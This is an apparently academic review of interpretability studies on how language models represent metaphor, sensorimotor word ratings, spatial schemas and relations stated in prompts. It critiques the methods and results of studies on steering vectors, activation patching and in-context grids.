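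Grammar might account for part of the match. The food list contains verbs such as "chew", nouns such as "recipe" and adjectives such as "stale", and the matching words for ideas are "ponder", "method" and "unoriginal". The war list also mixes actions, people and things. Moves from a verb to a noun may be partly alike in any domain. The shuffled baseline pairs verbs with adjectives, so it removes this grammatical match along with the metaphorical one. A fairer baseline would swap verbs only with verbs and nouns only with nouns.

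Size and importance avoid this problem, because all the words are adjectives. But both lists run from least to most, and two ordered scales may resemble each other without any metaphor linking them. The researchers also told the text-writing model which words were neighbours on the same scale, for example that "small" lies between "tiny" and "medium-sized". They did this because the model had confused neighbouring sizes, but the hints may have strengthened the order in both sets of vectors. Comparing size with an unrelated scale, such as age, would show whether its resemblance to importance is unusually close. A similar control for war could use hand-picked pairs from a domain that English speakers don't describe in terms of war, to see whether those also do better than shuffled pairings.

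None of these experiments shows that the models use the match. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for a mechanism like the boundary heads in Haiku, which rotate character counts until they align with line widths.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, give an example in which a match between domains does come with an ability. They trained small networks on two groups of invented entities connected by the same network of relations. They also taught the networks most of the correspondences between the groups, but held some back as a test. The networks memorized the facts first, then learned to combine them, and only later worked out the missing correspondences. This happened after the two groups had become aligned, and the network then got from an entity to its counterpart by adding a vector:

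e(counterpart) ≈ e(entity) + f

If f is the same for every entity, it cancels when we subtract one entity from another, so every move in one group is parallel to its counterpart in the other. The cosines between matching moves would then be close to 1, far above the ones Cowley and colleagues found for metaphors. So large language models can't get from war to argument just by adding one fixed vector, at least not between the steering vectors in that study. They would need some other map, such as a rotation, and nobody has shown that they apply one.

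### Literal and figurative uses of one word

Another approach is to compare literal and figurative uses of the same word. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) did this for "cold", "sharp", "bright" and "heavy" in Phi-2, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. For "cold", the literal prompt was about ice in a bucket and ended with "The temperature was", while the figurative prompt was about a chilly reception at a party and ended with "The atmosphere was".

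Tuomi subtracted the activation for one prompt from the activation for the other, then took the dot product of the difference with every token's unembedding. This shows which words the difference makes more likely. These were the results at layer 24:

| Word | Literal use | Words favoured | Figurative use | Words favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | ice | Celsius, Fahrenheit | a reception | tense, mood |
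| sharp | a razor | blade, stainless | a review | sarcastic, condescending |
| bright | a spotlight | blinding, intensity | a school class | gifted, proud |
| heavy | a barbell | load, exert | a room | gloomy, bleak |

Each figurative use leads to its own target domain. Tuomi tested whether there was also a general switch between literal and figurative by adding the figurative-to-literal direction for one word to a prompt about another. A general switch should have made the model take the second word literally. Instead, the direction for "cold" made the model continue "The tone was", from a prompt about a sharp review, with "below zero". The direction for "sharp" made it describe the atmosphere of the party as "sharp and unwelcoming".

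Tuomi suggests that the model represents a figurative use as the literal one plus an offset towards the target domain, and calls this a mechanistic version of conceptual metaphor theory. The offsets for "cold" and "heavy", which both have emotion as their target, had a cosine of 0.58, while the offset for "bright" was nearly at right angles to the others. But only the offset for "cold" restored the literal meaning at its natural strength, and the offset for "heavy" did not restore it even at double strength.

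A more basic flaw is that the prompts end in different nouns. "The temperature was" makes words like "Celsius" more likely, and "The atmosphere was" makes words for moods more likely, even without an earlier figurative use of "cold". Part of each offset probably comes from the difference between these nouns. The evidence is also limited to four words, chosen for illustration, in one model.

There is some evidence for a general switch between literal and metaphoric meaning. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, asked seven open models to label sentences such as "The welcome is warm" as literal or metaphoric. They searched the activation at the end of the sentence for a small set of directions that separated literal from metaphoric sentences across adjectives from eight domains, including temperature, taste and texture. Replacing the activation's values along these directions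 with the average for the opposite label flipped the model's answer in 64% to 84% of cases, depending on the model.

In Llama-3.1-8B, directions trained on all eight domains together worked better in every domain than directions trained on that domain alone. For adjectives of depth, the figures were 91% and 34%. The combined directions had more training data, but when the researchers used equal amounts of data with another model, Gemma-2-9B, the combined directions still did at least as well in six of the eight domains.

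These directions could encode the label the model is about to give rather than metaphor itself. Li and colleagues tested this by applying the same directions while the model explained what an adjective meant. For an icy pavement, Llama-3.1-8B's explanation changed from "extremely cold and slippery" to "extremely cold and unfriendly". But even at five times the normal intervention strength, explanations changed from literal to metaphorical in only 12% to 47% of cases, and from metaphorical to literal in 9% to 19%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may be partly specific to the labelling task.

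The two findings are compatible. A model could have a general signal that a word is figurative and still need a specific link from "icy" to "unfriendly". Neither the signal nor the link would show that the target domain is arranged like the source. If temperature gave structure to emotion, "cool", "warm" and "hot" should keep their relations to one another when people use them for moods. Tuomi's offset could test this, since adding the same vector to each word would leave the differences between them unchanged, but the experiment included only "cold".

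### The direction of the metaphor

Conceptual metaphor theory claims that metaphors borrow in only one direction. *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (2026) gives the example of someone being "forced" to make a decision without any physical force. According to the theory, the idea of obligation here borrows from the idea of force.

Spearman's ρ between two domains is the same in either order, so Cowley and colleagues' result supports WAR IS ARGUMENT as much as ARGUMENT IS WAR. It would also fit the idea that both domains share a more general pattern, such as two sides with opposed aims.

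Using only literal texts to compute the vectors doesn't solve this problem, because the models had already learned from ordinary English. A model learns which words tend to appear around "demolished" from sentences about buildings and also from sentences such as "I demolished his argument", an example from *SCIENCE IS EXPLORATION* (Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2024). Word statistics could give war and argument similar patterns, just as they arrange the months in a circle. English speakers may once have borrowed from war to talk about arguments, but the model could have learned the resulting patterns without doing the same.

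It is also unclear why a model trained only on text would treat the physical meaning as the original. In the procedure that Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan adapted, linguists look for a word's basic meaning, which tends to be more concrete, more closely related to bodily action and historically older, but isn't necessarily the most frequent. A person may know the physical meaning of "grasp" from using her hands, but a text-only model encounters both meanings only as text.

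### An experiment that could show borrowing

To show borrowing, researchers would have to change each domain in turn and measure the effect on the other. For example, they could train a copy of a model on invented reports in which armies that retreat early usually win, then ask it about debates in which a speaker backs down early, without using any words from warfare. If the copy now predicted that such speakers would win, an inference about war would have carried over to arguments. To test the other direction, they would train another copy on reports about debates and ask it about wars.

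Conceptual metaphor theory predicts that training a model on reports about war will change its answers about argument more than training it on reports about argument will change its answers about war. Equal effects would suggest that the two domains share a pattern and that neither is the source. If answers about cookery changed by a similar amount, that would mean only that the training had made the model favour giving up early in general. The two sets of reports would have to be equally convincing and equally well learned, because otherwise a difference between them could be mistaken for evidence that the metaphor runs in one direction.

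Intervening on activations during a single run would be faster but may miss the effect, because a model answering a question about a debate might not be representing war, even if its knowledge of debates developed out of its knowledge of war. An activation experiment could still show whether the model uses the match. Researchers could fit a map from war moves to argument moves on most of the word pairs, apply it to a move they had left out, such as surrendering, and add the result to the activation for "criticise". If the model then drew the conclusions that follow from conceding, it would be using the match to some extent.

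Researchers could also train models from scratch and vary what they learn first. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) finds that when simplified models learn in stages, knowledge about one entity transfers to a similar one only if the models learn that the entities are similar before learning the fact to be transferred. A similar experiment could teach some models about war before arguments and others in the reverse order, then compare what carries over.

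Removing the metaphors from the training text would test whether they produce the match, but this would be difficult at scale. In Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan's test on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, GPT-4o recognized 94% of the metaphorical uses but also labelled almost half of the literal uses as metaphorical. A filter built on GPT-4o would therefore delete much literal text about war.

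## Movement, touch and position in word meanings

A language model could learn the pattern of a metaphor's source domain, as it seems to for war, and still represent little of the movements and sensations that domain involves. Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate how strongly words involve the senses and parts of the body, and researchers can compare models with those ratings.

### Ratings by people and by models

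For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated almost 40,000 English words by how much they experience each one through six senses (touch, hearing, smell, sight, taste and sensations inside the body) and through actions of five body parts (foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, torso, and the rest of the head). The Glasgow norms cover 5,553 words and include ratings that aren't about a particular sense or body part, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is.

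In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and to PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google. For the senses and movement, they used the 4,442 words that appear in both sets. The instructions followed those for people, except that the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience a word through the body. They made this change because the models generated replies that they had no body when asked about their own experience.

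People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers compared how closely a model agreed with one person to how closely two people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of cases in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less closely than a second person did.

| Dimensions | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
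| Motor (5) | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Every success in the last two rows came from GPT-4. For hand and arm actions, it agreed with individual people more than they agreed with one another.

The researchers also compared how models and people arrange words relative to one another. They treated a word's six sensory ratings as a point, measured the distance between every pair of words, and correlated a model's distances with a person's. "Pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses", even though pasta and roses both have a smell. OpenAI's models matched people almost as well on the sensory ratings as on the non-sensorimotor ones, but did much worse on the motor ratings. Google's models already did much worse on the sensory ratings than on the non-sensorimotor ones, and did no worse on the motor ratings than on the sensory ones. The steady decline that Xu and colleagues describe therefore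 combines two different patterns, although movement was a weak point in both.

They offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. Writers may seldom describe how the body moves, or knowledge of movement may depend on experience more than knowledge of, say, colour does. More text might help in the first case but not in the second, and the ratings don't distinguish between the two explanations.

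The researchers collected the OpenAI ratings in mid-2023, so these models are now several generations old. The data are also answers to a prompt, not activations, so a low score could mean either that a model lacks the information or that it has the information but doesn't turn it into a number as people do.

### Whether training on images helps

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text alone. If images made the difference, the newer models should have improved most on dimensions related to sight. Xu and colleagues used human ratings to measure how strongly each dimension correlates with how visual a word is. The correlation is 0.69 for how easy a word is to imagine, while taste and torso movement hardly correlate with the visual ratings. The strength of this correlation explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over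 GPT-3.5, and 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of images, because OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed everything else that changed between the models. Later results indicate that learning from images doesn't ensure that a model can rate how visual words are as people do. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) finds that models with image training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were no better than others at these ratings. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, report a correlation of −0.08 between GPT-4o-mini's visual ratings and people's.

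### How much text conveys

Static word vectors come from simpler models and give a clearer view of what the text contains. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) explains that they avoid the risk that a model learned from images or had already seen the published ratings. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, trained a small network to predict all eleven Lancaster ratings from static vectors, then tested it on words left out of the training. With ratings scaled from 0 to 1, guessing the average for every word gave a mean squared error of 0.028, and predictions from word2vec vectors reduced this to 0.016. The network that used vectors from BERT, an older language model, was more accurate than guessing the average on every dimension, including the five for movement.

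The errors were smallest for taste and smell, which the SENSE paper takes as a sign that text conveys them well. But Wu and colleagues point out that people rate most words near zero on both. A predictor that ignored the word would also make small errors.

Wu and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings. Training on ratings of 2,358 English words raised the correlation between the model's arrangement of words and people's from 0.19 to 0.72 on an evaluation set of 1,572 words. Training on ratings of Dutch words raised it to 0.58 on the same English set. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the correlation for movement rose from 0.11 to 0.35.

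Ratings of a few thousand words don't show how much thousands of other words involve the hand, so most of that information must already have been in GPT-4o-mini. The training taught the model to express it as a rating. As with a probe, this doesn't show that the model normally uses the information. The improvement also depended on the task. When the researchers trained the model on sensory ratings recast as questions and answers, its direct ratings improved little, and not at all on five of the eleven dimensions.

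### Asking for ratings and asking what comes to mind

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared what 21 models can report with what they produce unprompted. They repeated an experiment in which people had listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave the example "hug, friends, joy, sun" for "sympathy". A hug counts as sensorimotor, friends as social and joy as an internal state, while the sun is only an association.

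For each noun, the researchers calculated what share of the answers fell into each category, then correlated the models' shares with people's across the nouns. The best model's correlation averaged about 0.37, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97, which is the correlation between two panels of people. Compared with people, models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and other internal states. They gave about as many sensorimotor answers overall, but for different nouns.

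The researchers then asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, with prompts such as "I relate this word with human emotion." The table compares the two tasks. "Motor" here is a single dimension for self-motion, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those for the five body parts in the Lancaster norms.

| Model | Free listing | Ratings, all | Ratings, sensory | Ratings, motor |
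|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.49 |

The human ceiling for ratings is about 0.89 in the paper's main text and 0.78 in its appendix, so the best models are either close to the ceiling or practically at it. The sensory ratings of large models no longer show the weakness that Xu and colleagues found in 2023, at least on these dimensions. Motor ratings remain poor in several of the strongest models, and they don't improve consistently with size. Free listing doesn't improve with size either, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma did about as well as Claude Sonnet.

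The gap between 0.37 and 0.97 exaggerates how much these models differ from a person. The ceiling comes from comparing one panel's average with another's, whereas each model is more like one participant who does the task ten times. A single person's answers would also match a panel less well. The original nouns were German, and the models received English translations. But in a second listing experiment without translation, the best model still reached only 0.33 to 0.36, against a ceiling of 0.91. The researchers regard the gap as specific to abstract words, but the best model reached only 0.53 for concrete nouns in the second experiment, which is also far below the human ceiling.

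The difference between the two tasks is harder to dismiss, because the ceiling for ratings also comes from panels and the models came close to it. A rating prompt names the dimension, so the model only has to retrieve or work out, say, how strongly "justice" relates to emotion. In free listing, the model has to mention emotion without being prompted. The models have much of the information but don't use it as people do. On Barsalou's account of embodied simulation, bodily and emotional content should come to mind unprompted, so listing tests that account more directly.

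Sparse autoencoder features suggest that a model can contain information that is missing from its answers. Chlapanis and colleagues examined two Gemma 3 models just before the models listed properties. For most dimensions, they found a feature whose activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Some features tracked the ratings better than the model's answers did. The smaller model's sensory ratings were almost uncorrelated with people's, but one of its features correlated with people's ratings on a sensory dimension at 0.58.

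However, that feature was active mostly on edible foods, so it's hardly a general representation of the senses. The label for a feature related to self-motion was "forceful or momentous events". When the researchers fixed the best sensory and motor features at a high value, sensorimotor answers increased by about 5% in each case. They treat this only as a check on the labels, because forcing a feature to be active doesn't show what the model does with it in an ordinary run.

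### Up and down

Image schemas such as balance and verticality connect bodily experience to abstract meaning. Wicke and Wachowiak (2024), in *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, repeated three older psychology experiments with the models of the time. In one, 27 people had rated how strongly 32 phrases containing "stand" relate to five schemas. On average, GPT-4's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.63 and LLaMA-2-70B's at 0.31. GPT-4's correlation fell only slightly, to 0.58, when synonyms replaced "stand", as in "pass the test of time".

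GPT-4 still misjudged some literal uses. It gave "the barometer stands at 30 inches" the lowest possible score for verticality, while people gave it 4.7 out of 7. Part of the problem was that each prompt contained only one phrase. GPT-4 rated "the clock stands on the mantle" 1 for balance when the phrase appeared alone, but 4 when the prompt also contained "stand in awe".

Another experiment used answers from people who had matched verbs such as "lifted" and "obeyed" to arrows. When Wicke and Wachowiak gave GPT-4 the arrows as text characters, its choices between horizontal and vertical correlated with people's at just over 0.8. With the original pictures, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images reached about 0.57, and two open vision models showed no correlation. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the drawings, which look unlike the photographs in the models' training data.

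Text therefore conveys many of the directions that people associate with verbs. But a model could learn that people put obedience on a vertical axis without representing obedience that way itself. Showing that a model represents obedience vertically would take the same kind of evidence as for high shelves and high rank.

### This and that

What "this" and "that" refer to depends on where the speaker is. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) describes scenes such as two people at opposite ends of a long table, with a plate of fruit near each of them and one in the middle. One person says "Eat that plate of fruit", somebody does, and the question is which plates are left. The options are the three plates and "All of the above", which can't be right because one plate has been eaten.

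The researchers put such questions to 320 native speakers of English or Chinese and to five models. The results table covers questions that used only "this" or "that", and counts answers that named the plate at one end of the speaker's table but not the other. The first number is the percentage that fit the speaker's viewpoint, in which "this" plate is the speaker's and "that" plate is at the far end. The second is the percentage that fit the reverse.

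| Sentence | English speakers | GPT-5.1, English | Chinese speakers | GPT-5.1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You say "this" | 76.5 / 18 | 80 / 0 | 85 / 11 | 80 / 2 |
| You say "that" | 81.5 / 18.5 | 54 / 0 | 52.5 / 44.5 | 38 / 2 |
| The other person says "this" | 62.5 / 37 | 70 / 0 | 86 / 10 | 72 / 0 |
| The other person says "that" | 64 / 34 | 36 / 0 | 53.5 / 45 | 52 / 4 |

English speakers often kept their own viewpoint when the other person spoke. Chinese speakers switched easily but were divided over the word for "that".

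Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the models understands the contrast, mainly because all five often chose "All of the above", which people almost never did. Their figures suggest a narrower conclusion. GPT-5.1 chose "All of the above" in 18% to 46% of cases, but when it named one end of the table, it was almost always right. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro never named the wrong end. These two models' errors seem to come from failing to work out what is left, not from misunderstanding the words. Qwen3 Max fits the researchers' conclusion better, since it chose "All of the above" in more than half of all cases and otherwise never distinguished "this" from "that".

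The other conclusion, that the models don't reproduce the difference between English and Chinese speakers, is better supported. GPT-5.1 almost always took the speaker's viewpoint in both languages, as a dictionary definition would suggest, while neither group of people was as consistent.

### Concepts learned from text alone

A different group, led by Ningyu Xu, reached a much more favourable conclusion about learning from text. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they showed LLaMA3-70B some examples of naming objects from descriptions, then had it do the same. They treated the activation from which the model predicted the word as its representation of the concept. They used models trained only to predict text, without later training on human feedback.

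Similarities between these activations correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for static word vectors. Classifying objects by their activations gave the right category, such as animals or food, 91% of the time. In 48 of 52 tests, such as ranking animals by speed, scales derived from the activations correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.5. A fitted linear map from the activations predicted some of the brain activity of people looking at pictures of the objects, including activity in visual areas.

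These results are compatible with the poor motor ratings because the two studies measured different things. Ningyu Xu and colleagues mostly tested whether concepts stand in the right relations to one another. A model can place "hammer" near "screwdriver" because both are tools, without encoding how much either involves the hand. Qihui Xu and colleagues asked directly about the hand, and their words included many abstract ones as well as objects. The descriptions used by Ningyu Xu and colleagues may also have helped the models. One description of the moon, "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", supplies the shape and brightness that a model would otherwise have to recall from the word alone.

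The studies partly agree where they overlap. When people had to pick the odd one out of three objects, LLaMA3-70B's activations predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with a ceiling of 68% and a chance level of 33%. These predictions were least accurate when people relied on colour or texture. The researchers compare this with people blind from birth, who learn about colour mainly by inference and whose knowledge of it differs from that of sighted people.

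Ningyu Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may not use these representations when it generates ordinary text. Training a probe on the same activations to predict the Lancaster motor ratings would make the two results easier to compare. An intervention could then test whether the model uses the information the probe finds. If a model relies on a representation of the foot to understand "kick", removing the part of the activation that predicts foot ratings should impair its predictions about kicking more than its predictions about throwing.

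## Relations stated in a prompt

A model learns what a hammer is from its training data, but a prompt can also contain facts that were not in that data. For example, the prompt "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." implies that Alice is Carol's grandmother, and a reader could work this out in two ways. They could place each person on a mental family tree while reading, with Carol two levels below Alice, or they could remember the two facts separately and combine them only when asked about Carol's grandmother.

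Placing people on a tree is like path integration, because each relation leads from one position to the next. If a model did this, its inference steps would be moves within the tree. Remembering separate facts requires only stored links between people, not positions.

### Words on a hidden grid

The best-known evidence that a model can build a map from a prompt comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. (The first author is Core Francisco Park, not the Kiho Park who studied category hierarchies.) They randomly assigned 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", to the squares of a four-by-four grid. They then generated a random walk between neighbouring squares and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list of words. The model was not shown the grid. It had to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the current word counted as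 correct.

The researchers averaged each word's activations over its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along their two main axes of variation. As the list grew, the 16 points came to form a grid in which each word had the same neighbours as in the hidden grid. When the hidden structure was a ring, the points formed a ring. In that case, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as expected of two fruits, but on opposite sides at layer 26, as in the hidden ring.

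The model keeps what it learned in training even after a prompt gives it a new arrangement. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two main axes of its representations still showed the calendar order. The scrambled ring appeared on the third and fourth axes, and with enough context the model's predictions followed it.

To measure how well the activations match a hidden layout, Park and colleagues used a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

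E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low if neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. The researchers took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

They also shifted the last word's activation along the two main axes to another word's position, then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. This happened in 57% of cases on the grid, compared with 16% after a random change. Adding a third axis raised the figure to 68%. They conclude that these axes have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

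Wurgaft and colleagues steered a model more precisely on the same kind of task, using a five-by-five grid and a nine-by-nine cylinder. They fitted a curved sheet, rather than a curve, to the average activations and another to the model's outputs. Distances along the two sheets correlated at 0.99 for both layouts, while straight-line distances between activations gave correlations of only 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. By moving an activation along its sheet, they could change the predicted row without changing the column, or the reverse. Moving it in a straight line made the prediction jump from the starting square to the final one.

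### A grid made from links

A model could produce these results without having the two-coordinate map they resemble. According to *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), the model may only be recalling pairs of words. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, the model can predict "bird" the next time it reaches "apple". Every consecutive pair in the walk is a pair of neighbours, so this rule always gives a valid answer.

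Two kinds of attention head can carry out the rule together. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the word after it. Induction heads then attend to the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word, and retrieve them. In a reproduction of the original experiment, Llama put about 90% of its probability on valid words after roughly 1,000 tokens. The table shows what happened when the critics switched off different heads.

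| Heads switched off | Probability on valid words |
|---|---|
| None | about 90% |
| 32 random heads | about 85% |
| 4 strongest induction heads | about 60% |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 40% |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 60% |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 30% |

The model predicted badly without the 32 induction heads but the grid was still there, whereas the grid lost its order without the 32 previous-token heads. The critics suggest that the grid is a by-product of copying. Each word's activation takes in something from the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. The average activation for "apple" over many occurrences is therefore a mixture of "apple" and all its neighbours.

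They tested this idea without a language model. They gave each of the 16 words a random vector, added the average of its neighbours' vectors, and plotted the results. One round of mixing was enough to turn a shapeless cloud into a recognizable grid.

To see why this works, suppose ten words form a ring. Their vectors start with length 1, all at right angles, and each word adds half of each neighbour's vector. The dot product of two resulting vectors then depends on how far apart the words are around the ring.

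| Steps apart on the ring | Dot product |
|---|---|
| 0 (the same word) | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 or more | 0 |

As with the seasons, scores that depend only on the distance around a cycle produce a circle. Each vector in this example contains only a record of which words are next to its own word, not a position. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues prove that activations which minimize the Dirichlet energy, without all collapsing to one point, have main axes that match the coordinates given by a standard method for drawing a network from its list of links.

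Steering doesn't settle whether the model uses a map or recalls pairs. If it recalls pairs, it uses the last word's activation to look up that word's neighbours, and by a late layer the activation may already contain them. Making the activation resemble another word's would then lead the model to that other word's neighbours, even without a map.

Park and colleagues had rejected a copying explanation because the model's accuracy didn't rise as it would if one or two occurrences of a word were enough for perfect recall. That result doesn't rule out copying by heads that recall less reliably. But as proponents of the copying account acknowledge, mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, because previous-token heads work from the start of the list.

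### Moving two squares

A map should help with questions that recalling pairs can't answer directly, such as which word lies two squares below "apple". *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of words two squares apart in one direction, then asked for the word two squares from a new word in the same direction. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right.

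Some models exceeded 75% on the same grid when the prompt stated each word's coordinates outright, so grasping the rule wasn't the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the map is largely "inert", meaning a probe or plot can find it but the model doesn't use it. Models struggled even to predict an ordinary next word when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a separate reply, although the layout was just as clear in their activations. Leading commercial models that write out their reasoning had some success with the rules, but not reliably.

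Models can sometimes use the map. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved problems before the one to be answered. Each problem had its own walk, with the words in different squares, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one to another. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families, and it improved even when the solved problems used a different layout from the final one.

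The solved problems moved the grid into other directions in the activations but didn't make it any easier to read. A probe trained on prompts with solved problems therefore failed on prompts without them. To test whether the models used the grid, Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe to tell which words were neighbours, erased the directions it relied on, and repeated the process. Compared with erasing random directions, this did more damage when the prompt contained solved problems.

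So with enough guidance, the models use information about the layout. But the researchers erased information about which words are neighbours, and a model needs that information whether it reads two coordinates off a map or follows one link and then another.

### Three people and two links

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) try to distinguish between these possibilities. Their prompts state two relationships among three people or things, then ask about a third relationship that follows from them. The 14 settings are of four types: family trees; orderings, such as who is taller or which town is further east; signed interactions, such as gene networks in which one gene's effect on another can be positive or negative; and equivalences, such as whether two variables are equal.

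They tested 11 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models received no worked examples and had to answer in one word, without writing out any reasoning. In most settings, those with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably. They did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on associations with the names.

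To learn how the models store the relationships, the researchers ran what they call mosaic experiments. They recorded the activations at every word of the two statements, in every layer, for two or more prompts. They then combined parts of these recordings into a new set of activations, the mosaic, and held it fixed while the model processed a question. This is large-scale patching, and it needs no probe because the model's answer shows which relationships the mosaic supports. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times with different names.

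### Putting Eve in Beth's place

The first mosaic tests whether a relationship is stored as a fact about one person. The control prompt is the one about Alice, Beth and Carol. The donor prompt is "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." The researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve", then asked the model about Eve.

The model named Alice as Eve's mother and gave almost no extra probability to Daisy. This is the result expected if the model stores a family structure separately from the names that fill it, because Eve would then take over Beth's role and have Alice as her mother. If the model had instead tagged Eve with the fact "has mother Daisy", the tag would have moved with her, and the model should have answered Daisy.

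The model also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, which is more surprising because the second sentence in the mosaic still reads "Beth has daughter Carol". The model must have recorded that the daughter in the first sentence and the mother in the second are the same person, and Eve had taken that person's role. When the researchers asked who Alice's daughter was, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names belonged to the same role.

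The model might track roles by word order alone. To test this, the researchers swapped the activations for Alice and Beth, so that each was in the other's slot. In a separate test, they used extra spaces to record each name at the other's position in the text. If the model relied on word order, its answers should have made Beth Alice's mother, but they hardly changed in either test.

### Adding a name to a role

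Qin and colleagues then asked how the model attaches a name to a role. The simplest possibility is addition:

activation ≈ vector for the name + vector for the role

If this is right, subtracting Daisy's activation as the first person in a chain from her activation as the last person cancels her name. What remains is the difference between the two roles:

(Daisy + last) − (Daisy + first) = last − first

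The researchers computed this difference from two donor prompts. They added it to Alice's activation and subtracted it from Carol's, which should turn "Alice + first" into "Alice + last" and "Carol + last" into "Carol + first". The model then answered as if the two had swapped places, with Carol as the grandmother. The swap worked in most settings and models.

The shift is the same for every name, which is one requirement for a move within a structure. But the researchers applied this shift themselves. The result shows how the model stores who is in which role, but not how it gets from Alice to Carol when it answers a question.

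### Working out Carol's place

The key experiment tests when the model combines the two relationships. The model might work out each person's place as it reads, which Qin and colleagues call prospective composition, or it might store the links and combine them once it has a question, which they call retrospective composition.

The control prompt is again "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The donor prompt changes only the first relationship: "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The mosaic keeps the control prompt's activations except at "has daughter Carol", where it uses the donor's.

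We can work out what each hypothesis predicts by placing the generations on a scale, with Alice at 0 and each daughter one level below her mother. This is a simplification, since a full coordinate system would also need to separate sisters.

| | Beth's level | Carol's level | Carol is Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control prompt | −1 | −2 | granddaughter |
| Donor prompt | 1 | 0 | sister |
| Mosaic, if the model stores positions | −1 | 0 | sister |
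| Mosaic, if the model stores links | – | – | granddaughter |

If the model composes relationships as it reads, the donor's activations at "Carol" contain her position in the donor family, which is in the same generation as Alice. If it stores each link separately, the activations contain only that Carol is Beth's daughter, which is true in both prompts. The model would then combine this with the control prompt's first link and treat Carol as Alice's granddaughter.

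The answers generally matched the control prompt, as the stored links predict. The pattern was similar across the 14 settings and across models.

### Where positions seem to matter

There were exceptions, most clearly in the family trees. One appeared in Gemma-3-27B, the paper's main example, when the researchers swapped the two prompts. The mosaic then started with "Alice has mother Beth" and took "has daughter Carol" from the donor prompt, in which Carol is Alice's granddaughter. Stored links would make Carol Alice's sister, but on some questions the model followed the donor prompt instead.

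The exchange might have carried over a copy of the donor's first link along with Carol. But it also disrupted the model's answer to a question about Beth and Carol, whose relationship is the same in both prompts. Positions explain this better, because the mosaic has Beth at level 1 and Carol at level −2. Beth is then three levels above Carol and no longer looks like her mother.

With the same mosaic, Gemma's answer to another two-step question followed the control prompt, as expected if it was using stored links. Gemma may therefore hold both kinds of information and use one or the other depending on the question. Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which it uses.

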